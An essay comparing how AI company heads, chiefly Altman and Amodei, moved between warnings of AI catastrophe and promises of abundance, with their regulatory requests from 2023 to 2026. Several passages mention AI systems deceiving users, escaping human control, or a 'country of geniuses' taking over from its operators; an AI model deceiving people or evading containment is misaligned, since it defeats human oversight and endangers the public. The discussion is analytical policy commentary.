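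In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI expected to give people more control over the technology, including by open-sourcing more of it, and to "accept that there is a balance between safety and individual empowerment". He wrote that some safety limits would be necessary and unpopular, but he thought that, on the whole, "trending more towards individual empowerment" was the right direction as AGI came closer. The other likely path he could see was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and control of their people.

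In February 2023, Altman had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise: "As our systems get closer to AGI, we are becoming increasingly cautious." He added that OpenAI would be more cautious than many users would like. He expected safety measures to annoy people in both years, but in 2023 OpenAI was going to accept more of that annoyance over time, while in 2025 he was weighing such measures against other aims and leaning towards those aims.

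Some of this contrast may be less stark than it looks. Altman had loosened his definition of AGI, from systems generally smarter than humans to systems that can tackle complex problems "at human level, in many fields", and a less capable AGI calls for less caution. A company can also let adults ask a chatbot for what they like and still test its models rigorously. Open-sourcing models is harder to reconcile with his 2023 position, because he wanted standards for when a developer should pull a model from use, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

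Altman also wrote in the essay that AI could easily upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and that this might require early intervention. He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI to use. These concerns are about who gets the benefits, and he stated them more concretely than he had in 2023.

### "Disastrous": the Senate hearing of May 2025

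Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", by attacking European regulation and Biden's executive order. Fortune (2025) recalled Altman's earlier proposal for a federal licensing agency but added that this hearing was all about geopolitics. The two Senate appearances are still the best pair to compare, since he spoke to members of the same chamber under similar conditions, although each committee had chosen its frame before he testified.

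In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman still treated safety as a condition of success, writing that "AGI's full potential won't be realized unless it's safe." He acknowledged that the capabilities behind scientific breakthroughs would also create new areas of risk, but he expected the good from AGI to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". In 2023 he had made a similar claim only about the tools OpenAI had already released. In 2025, OpenAI was confident it would reach AGI while Trump was in office.

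Altman wanted Congress to help make sure that an American-led AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote, and described Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that he had announced with Trump in January. At the hearing, he told the committee, "I don't want to live in Europe either." He also put aside his script to talk about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis during the internet boom, and said he hoped the next child like him would also be American.

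Later, Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and mocked a failed California bill as a motor-vehicle office for registering AI models. He then asked how much it would hurt America's chances of winning the race to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman gave his famous answer, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

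Lima-Strong summarized this more broadly, writing that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about requiring approval, and a developer can vet its own model without anyone's approval, as OpenAI already did. Cruz's wording also made disagreement awkward, because few witnesses will defend something the chairman has just called heavy-handed and European. Cruz later told Fox Business, in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, that all four witnesses had agreed such an approach would be disastrous. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft did say they agreed with Altman, but Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave complained only about a patchwork of rules.

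Altman explained his answer to the loaded question by telling the committee that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country whose rules hold back any one of them will lose customers to foreign products. That is an argument against a narrow licence as well as a broad one. He was also nervous about standards "being set too early" and preferred that the industry work them out before a government body adopted them. In 2023 he had wanted government to convene a wide range of experts to write and update the standards for licensed systems. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

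Right after the exchange with Cruz, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, gave Altman an easy chance to qualify his answer. Schatz said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, but that most people accepted the need for some guardrails. He asked whether Altman thought self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. He did not repeat his earlier support for licensing the most powerful models. He said that policy could easily go too far, and that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of that.

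Altman still supported some regulation. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that it should depend on the level of risk, said that of course there had to be some guardrails, and favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But an effective licensing system will sometimes slow a company down, because the agency must be able to withhold a licence.

### After the hearing

A month later, in June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* put alignment first again. Altman thought the best path might be to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that some things would "go really wrong", but trusted society to adapt. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interest, which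 is a fair example but much milder than grievous harm to the world.

In 2025, Altman did not say who would check that a developer had solved alignment before it moved on to distribution. In 2023, he had proposed an international inspection agency for this. He now wanted the world to start discussing, as soon as possible, the "broad bounds" within which people could use AI.

In September 2025 Altman published *Abundant Intelligence*, a short post about infrastructure in which the only danger is a shortage of computing capacity. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of capacity, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on Earth, and that no one would want to choose between them. He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In February 2023 he had thought that the most advanced developers might one day need to limit how fast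 they increased the computing power used to train new models. He no longer mentioned that limit, though he could in principle want both it and the factory, since the factory would also serve people using existing models.

### Did he reverse himself?

The texts are easier to compare side by side, with the risk, the tone and the request kept apart.

| Date and kind of text | Main dangers named | Tone | What he or OpenAI asked for |
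|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, company post | Misaligned superintelligence; an autocracy with a decisive lead | Hopeful and fearful at once | Audits, perhaps limits on computing growth, government insight into large training runs |
| 16 May 2023, Senate | Increasingly powerful models that could endanger public safety and national security | Earnest, cooperative | Licensing or registration above a threshold, tests before release, a licensing agency |
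| 22 May 2023, company post | Existential risk from superintelligence | Grave | International inspections, possibly a yearly cap on capability growth |
| July 2024, op-ed | Authoritarian control of AI | Urgent | Security, infrastructure, export rules, international norms |
| September 2024, essay | Job disruption; too little computing power | Exultant | Nothing from government |
| 7 February 2025, company post | Misuse and autonomy, as items in a company framework | Businesslike | Nothing binding; recommendations on growth to follow |
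| 9 February 2025, essay | Mass surveillance; a bad balance between capital and labour | Confident | Nothing definite; perhaps a "compute budget" for everyone |
| 8 May 2025, Senate | An authoritarian victory in AI; rules that slow American companies | Patriotic | Infrastructure, legal clarity, light regulation |
| June 2025, essay | Misalignment; concentrated power; lost jobs | Serene | A public conversation about limits |

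Altman may not have reversed himself, because he could have opposed approval for ordinary AI products while favouring it for superintelligence. In 2023 he asked for licences only for models far more capable than those of the day, and he called licences burdensome for anything less. Cruz asked about a process "for AI" in general.

Altman's own forecasts weaken this defence. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". By that description, OpenAI was the kind of developer he had wanted an authority to inspect. If he still held his May 2023 position, the time to press it was spring 2025, when he appeared before a Senate committee. He let the proposal drop when, by his own account, the conditions he had attached to it were being met.

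Altman reversed his position on one policy request, that the government should have to approve the most powerful models, but not his beliefs as a whole. He was already promising a richer world in 2023, in language nearly as strong as that of his later essays. In *Governance of superintelligence*, he and his co-authors called the coming economic growth "astonishing". He had always wanted the United States to lead and opposed heavy rules for ordinary models. Both *Governance of superintelligence* and *The Gentle Singularity* contain the idea that users should have a lot of freedom within wide bounds that society sets.

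Altman's claims about the risk are harder to judge. He stopped using the word "existential" in his essays, and the dangers he described in most detail became those that more AI, or more American AI, would cure. But he never wrote that he had been wrong about misaligned superintelligence, or gave a new estimate of how likely it was. When he explained his change of mind to Schatz, he cited a growing fear of bad regulation and did not say that AI worried him less.

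Altman dropped his request for licences in two stages. The four steps in his July 2024 op-ed, published more than three months before Trump won the election, did not include them, and neither did *The Intelligence Age*. He did not speak against government approval until May 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House. The change of administration may well have made him blunter, but it can't explain why he had already stopped asking for licences.

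Altman has since moved partway back towards talking about danger. In April 2026, he warned in *Our principles* (2026) that widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed". That summer, company heads and their employees argued publicly over whether to spread powerful AI widely or restrict it. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

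## Did Dario Amodei's optimistic essay replace his warnings?

Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* a few weeks after Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, and the two essays describe much the same optimistic future. Amodei kept warning of catastrophe after his essay, and the odds he gave for it were no lower in 2025 than in 2023. He did ask less of government for a while, which is easy to miss because he kept talking about the danger.

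### The warnings of 2023

On 10 July 2023, six weeks after the release of the extinction statement, an interviewer at a conference in Utah asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, thought the answer would comfort some people and terrify others. By October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) was quoting Amodei as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Both ranges are rough guesses in answer to slightly different questions, so the difference between 20 and 25 percent means little.

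Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July, sorted AI's dangers by how soon he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Further off, systems that act on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He called these last risks "at least potentially real" and noted that he had signed the extinction statement. But he thought they were too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested starting with nearer dangers as practice.

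Amodei spent most of his testimony on biology. Some steps in a biological attack require specialist knowledge that people cannot get from Google or textbooks, and Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI could supply it. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

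He based that forecast on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these trends imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. They are a weaker guide to when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. At Bletchley that autumn, Amodei acknowledged that such timing was very difficult to predict.

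He asked the senators for three things:

- a secure supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on companies' servers, to keep the technology away from "bad actors" and preserve the American lead;
- compulsory safety tests, which new models would have to pass during development and again before release, much as cars and aircraft do;
- money for the science of testing, which was still in its infancy, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in charge.

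Amodei acknowledged that, because AI systems are so hard to control, strict standards under his second request might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

Both of Amodei's later themes are already in this testimony. His first reason for building such a dangerous technology was its benefits, such as faster treatments for cancer and cheaper energy. His second was that if the United States gave it up, adversaries would have it to themselves. He also thought that controls on the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. He used competition to argue for regulation, whereas Altman used it in May 2025 to argue against government approval of models.

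At the Bletchley summit, Amodei described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. The company had published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first of its kind from a major AI developer. According to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, it was a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic will not release it or train a more powerful one until specified safeguards are in place. The rules define AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling germs:

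- **Level 1** is for systems with little or no risk, such as a chess program.
- **Level 2** covered the chatbots of 2023.
- **Level 3** begins when a model would be of real use to someone planning a catastrophic attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may then release it only if expert testers cannot get such information out of it, which Amodei said would take research breakthroughs.
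- **Level 4** adds the danger of systems that escape human control. The company had not yet defined it exactly.

Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped officials would turn the best parts into testing regimes with real oversight. One reader of the published remarks complained that this still allowed companies to race towards AGI. That is true. Amodei wanted a way to make companies pause at particular points, and had never proposed to stop them.

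### What the essay assumes

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he had said so little about AI's benefits until then. He gives four reasons. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do about them, so he can make more difference there. AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from the downsides, and he thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own business. He is put off by company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. And he thinks that science-fiction trappings such as uploaded minds make people take serious forecasts less seriously. (He breaks this last rule at the end, with an apology in a footnote, to discuss a novel by Iain M. Banks.)

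Amodei wrote the essay partly to get people to deal with the risks. He thought fear was not enough to motivate them and that "we need hope as well", in the form of something to fight for that would help people rise above their squabbles. In *The Intelligence Age*, by contrast, Altman simply expected that "we" would solve the remaining problems.

Amodei's optimistic essay describes a world in which people have already dealt with the risks of AI. He tries to show what powerful AI could do "if everything goes right", and he puts misalignment aside in a parenthesis, remarking that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He confirmed this reading in his 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed". Most of the earlier essay's forecasts are therefore conditional on safety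 research succeeding, and they do not imply that it will.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expects it to eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years.

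Amodei is less confident about topics further from laboratory science. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it can help democracy's opponents as well and seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he admits that he has no clear answer to what should replace it.

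Amodei does emphasize opportunity and treat delay as the danger when he writes about medicine. He thinks bureaucracy slows clinical trials more than it should, and that regulators who approved the COVID vaccines in nine months could arguably have done it in two. He also lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fears have held back. Vance would make a similar complaint about AI rules in Paris, but Amodei does not extend his criticism of drug regulation to AI.

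Much of the essay's section on peace is about competition between democracies and their adversaries. Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", a name taken from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would first try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use that lead to achieve military superiority and to offer a share in AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy to promote democracy, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version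 of the moment when the cold war ended and democracy seemed to have won.

This plan is in tension with Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he accepted that safety tests might slow AI down considerably. In the essay he wants the democracies to scale quickly, and he does not discuss what the coalition should do if its own models fail a test while a rival is close behind. His earlier answer still works in principle, because a large enough lead leaves time for caution. But the coalition would have to be willing to give up some of that lead, and Amodei does not ask it to in the essay.

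### Did the essay mislead its readers?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. A critic there suspected that Amodei had set out to make ordinary people feel good about AI rather than tell them what they most needed to know. In the critic's view, Anthropic, which sold AI, had given the public a long and attractive account of the good outcome but no equally readable account of human extinction. The critic also complained that the company habitually wrote of "catastrophic" risk, a term that can cover anything from the end of humanity to $100 million in damage.

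Other readers answered that Amodei had stated the risks elsewhere, naming existential risk in his Senate testimony and signing the extinction statement. One added that the essay's premise is that alignment has been solved, and another said that describing what a good future might look like is perfectly coherent.

These replies show that Amodei had not hidden his views. They do not fully answer the objection, because most people who read a popular essay do not read written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Someone who read only the essay would learn from its first paragraph that Amodei thought most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, but not that he feared biological attacks within a few years, or what it would mean for an AI system to escape control. The critic doubted that a matching essay on the dangers would soon follow, and Amodei's came fifteen months later.

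Another LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, attacks the essay's premise. It asks readers to imagine humans confined to a data centre run by less intelligent beings, and finds it plausible that, with careful planning, the humans could take control of the world outside. A country of AI geniuses might do the same to its human operators, or bad actors might seize the data centre and put the geniuses to work. The analogy assumes that the geniuses would want to get out, whereas Amodei assumes that safety researchers have prevented them from wanting to. The disagreement is about whether an author may assume this when nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

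### The following winter

In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said the essay was "not a change in how seriously I take the risks", though perhaps a change in how he talks about them. He had come to think that people who hear only about risks will think only about those. He also wanted someone "from the risk side" to describe the benefits in detail, because he found that the investors and companies who praised AI seldom gave specifics.

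An author's account of his own motives is weak evidence, and Amodei had a commercial reason to make AI sound attractive. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) put Anthropic's value at $19 billion at the time. But his conduct in the following months is consistent with what he told Fridman.

At a San Francisco conference that same November, Amodei mocked venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that restricting AI means restricting math. He replied that everything is math in that sense, including the human brain. He conceded that the models of the day weren't smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, but he expected that to change with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He warned that developers would have to control agents better than they controlled chatbots.

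On 29 January 2025 he turned to China. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made American controls on chip exports "even more existentially important" than before. Many people had drawn the opposite conclusion, that if good AI no longer needed so many chips, there was little point in withholding them. Amodei's argument against this runs as follows:

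1. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly what one should expect.
2. Companies do not pocket such savings. They spend the money on training smarter models, so AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.
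3. Several American companies will have that many chips. Whether China does depends on export controls, since smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.
4. If China gets the chips, it may put more of its AI to military use and take a commanding lead. If it doesn't, the United States and its allies will lead, perhaps for good, because AI can help to build better AI.

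In a footnote he added that the aim was to keep authoritarian governments from military dominance, and that everyone, including China, should share the benefits for science and medicine. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his position less kindly, as a choice between living under all-powerful American AI and living under all-powerful Chinese AI. This summary omits the footnote, but it fairly reflects how little Amodei worried in the essay about an American lead. In November he had told Fridman that he found the concentration and abuse of power "very frightening", but in January he asked who would hold the power and did not discuss misuse of American models or loss of control over them.

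Amodei's use of the word "existential" also changed. In his 2023 testimony it described the danger that AI might pose to humanity, and in the DeepSeek essay it described the importance of keeping chips from China. But he had advocated competition before DeepSeek. He had argued for tighter controls a few weeks before the essay, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and had outlined the policy to the Senate in 2023. He also continued to discuss AI's dangers. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, interviewed him in February, the topics included the fact that DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons.

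On 11 February, as the Paris summit closed, Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity" and proposed three subjects to top the next summit's agenda. The first was ensuring that democracies lead in AI and prevent authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance. The second was security, covering both the misuse of AI for weapons and the "autonomous risks" of the systems themselves. The company cited the *International AI Safety Report* and its own evidence that models can deceive their users if they are not trained very carefully. The third was economic disruption, possibly the largest change to the labour market in human history, which Anthropic wanted governments to start measuring.

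Anthropic also wrote that AI might offer greater economic, scientific and humanitarian opportunities than any technology before it. It did not object to the enthusiasm in Paris but complained that governments were moving too slowly on everything else, when the country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. OpenAI expected similarly fast progress, but its post about the summit, published four days earlier, had mainly described its own safety work and the growth Europe could gain.

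Amodei's stated odds of disaster did not fall either. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that, when asked in September 2025 about the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well. The 25 percent figure is at the top of the range he gave in 2023.

### What he asked of government

California's SB 1047 is the easiest place to compare the two companies' requests, because both had to take a position on the same text. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic had suggested changes, that legislators had adopted some of them, and that the company felt "quite positively" about the final version, though it still saw drawbacks. He said that no other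 AI company supported the bill in any detail, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were "pretty staunchly against" it.

OpenAI could have opposed the state bill and still wanted a federal law. But in his July 2024 op-ed, Altman no longer asked for the federal licences he had proposed in 2023.

Amodei told Fridman that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were not enough, because some dangers remain if only three of five companies are careful. He also said that nobody should trust companies to keep promises that no one enforces, though he hoped Anthropic would keep its own. He wanted a law by the end of 2025 and said he would be worried if there wasn't one by then.

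Amodei shared some of Altman's distaste for regulation. He thought Europe's GDPR had slowed innovation, and he called parts of the first version of SB 1047 clunky. He also worried that if a law made companies hire lawyers and run pointless tests on harmless models, people would conclude that the safety risks were nonsense and form a lasting consensus against any regulation. So he wanted "surgical" rules aimed only at the gravest risks. He said he might have opposed regulation altogether in an ordinary industry, but the dangers of AI warranted "an unusually strong response".

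His requests had nonetheless become milder. In July 2023 he wanted a law barring the sale of models that failed safety tests. In February 2025 Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the risks. Such rules would require a developer to tell the truth about a dangerous model but would still allow its release. Nothing in the February statement matches his earlier readiness to slow the industry down, although a short statement after a summit may not contain everything a company wants, and Amodei had just seen a more ambitious bill fail. He returned to a stronger position in June 2026, when he proposed giving government the power to block dangerous AI, though he also wanted regulators to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

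Amodei and Altman therefore differ over whether government should impose binding rules on their companies, more than over how optimistic they are. Both expect abundance and want the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei made some concessions even on binding rules.

Amodei told Fridman that the division between "Doomers" and "Accelerationists" probably matters less than the one between people who think AI is moving fast and people who don't. In October 2024, for example, he used the image of a country of geniuses in a data centre to describe AI that would cure diseases. In January 2025 he used it to describe the power China might gain with enough chips, and two weeks later Anthropic used it to warn of a coming shock to security and jobs. His hopes for AI, his concern about rivalry with China and his warnings all follow from one forecast of how capable AI will soon be, and he had raised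 all three in the Senate in 2023. His abundance essay is therefore poor evidence that he had joined the turn from safety to opportunity. The milder requests of early 2025 are better evidence, but they show at most a partial move.

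## Did other company leaders move the same way?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who headed Microsoft's AI division by 2025, both signed the extinction statement. The list of signatories displayed by the Center for AI Safety does not include Sundar Pichai or Mark Zuckerberg, though it does include James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Hassabis and Suleyman are the test of whether Altman's change was part of a wider one, because they had given a warning that they could later drop. Pichai and Zuckerberg show how optimistic a company head could sound without having such a warning to drop.

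Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman stopped warning in 2025.

### Hassabis

Hassabis mostly gave interviews, which are harder to compare than essays. The interviewer chooses the subject and an editor chooses the quotations, so he will seem preoccupied with danger if he is asked about it. The fairest comparison is between two interviews he gave around AI summits, one to the Guardian shortly before Bletchley and one to Axios in Paris.

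He told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said governments had been too slow to respond to global warming and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, which reproduces much of the interview, lists help with making biological weapons and the existential threat from superintelligent systems among the dangers. He wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, followed by an international AI safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI.

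Milmo (2023), in *Hope or horror?*, reported that even then Hassabis did not count himself among the pessimists. Hassabis thought the systems of 2023 posed no risk, but that the next few generations might once they could plan and remember.

In Paris, Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He still held that rules had to be international, because otherwise countries would compete, but he no longer had a specific plan for achieving this. He brought up climate change again, this time as a bad sign: "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." In 2023 he had argued for acting early on AI because the response to global warming had been slow, but by 2025 that slow response made him doubt that countries would act together at all. There is little sign that he feared AI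 any less than before.

His later remarks that year fit this reading. Geo News' *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that in June he wanted "smart, adaptable regulation" and more international cooperation, which he thought would be hard in the geopolitical climate. Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025) reported that in April his company had published a safety paper warning that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity". Researchers at the lab wrote the paper, so it doesn't give Hassabis's own estimate, but it shows what Google DeepMind was willing to publish two months after the Paris summit.

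He also talked about abundance. In August 2025 he predicted change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes this from another Guardian interview. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that he described a future of "radical abundance" in February 2026. That language sounds like Altman's, but later that month, at a summit in Delhi, he called for urgent research into AI's threats, according to Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

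In July 2026, Hassabis put both halves of his message into one essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He foresees an era in which resources may no longer limit human progress. He also writes that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and proposes an American standards body to test the most capable models. It would resemble FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and would get most of its money from the AI industry.

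A model would count as "frontier-class" once it exceeded certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks. At first, its developer would voluntarily submit it up to 30 days before release to be tested for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

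This is close to the licensing system that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 and had dropped by 2025. Hassabis has also reversed his own approach, since he would now start with one country and hope that others followed. His forecasts may explain some of the urgency. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), and seven months later he thought it was probably "only a few short years away".

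### Suleyman

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. In his September 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argued that societies had to keep AI and synthetic biology under human control, and that history gave little reason to expect success. He and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt also called for an international body like the IPCC to monitor AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

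*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), published on 6 November, has most of the features of an abundance essay. Suleyman expects superhuman medical AI within a few years, cheap and plentiful renewable energy before 2040, and an AI companion for everyone who wants one. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at best. He calls technology the greatest engine of progress in history and says people need "much, much more of it".

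Suleyman then asks, under the heading "Containment is necessary", how anyone could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. Because the system would keep changing itself, developers would have to contain and align it forever, and every company and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met, in industry or in safety research, has a "reassuring answer".

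Suleyman proposes building something less general. His "humanist superintelligence" would tend to consist of systems for particular fields, with limits on how far they can act on their own. He expects these to be easier to contain. That is plausible for a program that only diagnoses patients, but less plausible for the companion, because a system that helps its user study, work and get things done has to be good at nearly everything. He also admits that a company that shows restraint could lose its lead, since less safe systems might develop faster. He writes that overcoming this will take coordination among companies and governments. He would welcome norms and laws but doesn't propose any in particular.

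He thus kept his warning, but his requests to government became vaguer. He had commercial reasons to combine hope with caution. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted that Microsoft had just renegotiated its deal with OpenAI and wanted to catch up in a crowded race, and a late entrant can gain by presenting itself as the safe one. But he also told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", which he would hardly have said if he were mainly trying to match the mood in Washington.

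### Pichai

Heads of the largest technology companies rarely warned of extinction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Pichai had been more cautious. In January 2020 he wrote in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate. In April 2023, when an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him about the downsides, he said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

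Pichai (2025) gives no answer like that in his Paris speech, *The AI Action Summit*. He mentions factual errors, deepfakes and other misuse, along with the effects of AI on jobs, energy and unequal access. He uses the word "safety" once, about people escaping the Los Angeles wildfires. Most of the speech is about what AI can already do and how cheap it has become. The price developers paid to process a million tokens, the small units of information that models handle, had fallen from four dollars to 13 cents in 18 months.

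His line about "missing out" comes near the end, just after he says that a golden age of innovation is not guaranteed. He supports it by arguing that every generation expects new technology to make its children's lives worse and is almost always wrong. He said he had been uncomfortable watching his own children learn maths with smartphones, but they had "turned out just fine". This is a fair reply to worries about smartphones, but it doesn't address the worry he voiced in 2023, because no earlier technology could have escaped human control in that way.

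Pichai's policy requests changed much less than his tone. In Paris he wanted governments to address risks without stifling innovation, to fill gaps in existing laws instead of writing entirely new ones, and to align their rules across countries. In 2020 he had also favoured proportionate rules, international alignment and the use of existing law, and had cited Europe's GDPR as a foundation to build on. His most notable requests in 2025 were for governments to drive investment in infrastructure and training and to adopt AI themselves.

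Pichai's optimism also predated Paris. In September 2024, around the time *The Intelligence Age* appeared, he told world leaders that they had a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" (*UN Summit of the Future*), a phrase he used again in Paris. Google's *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* has nearly the same sentence about missing out, so that sentence was probably a stock line at the company. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, he predicted "hyperprogress" and still said that the best outcomes were not guaranteed (The Statesman, *'Best outcomes of AI are not guaranteed'*, 2026).

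### Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg had the fewest earlier warnings about AI to take back. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers*, a history of modern AI, that Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. When an interviewer asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical".

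Mark Zuckerberg moved a little towards caution in *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta published in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish fewer of its models. Meta gave up little by saying so, since a company that keeps its best models to itself can also charge for them. The rest of the essay is about personal freedom and glasses that see and hear what their owner does, and it makes no requests of government.

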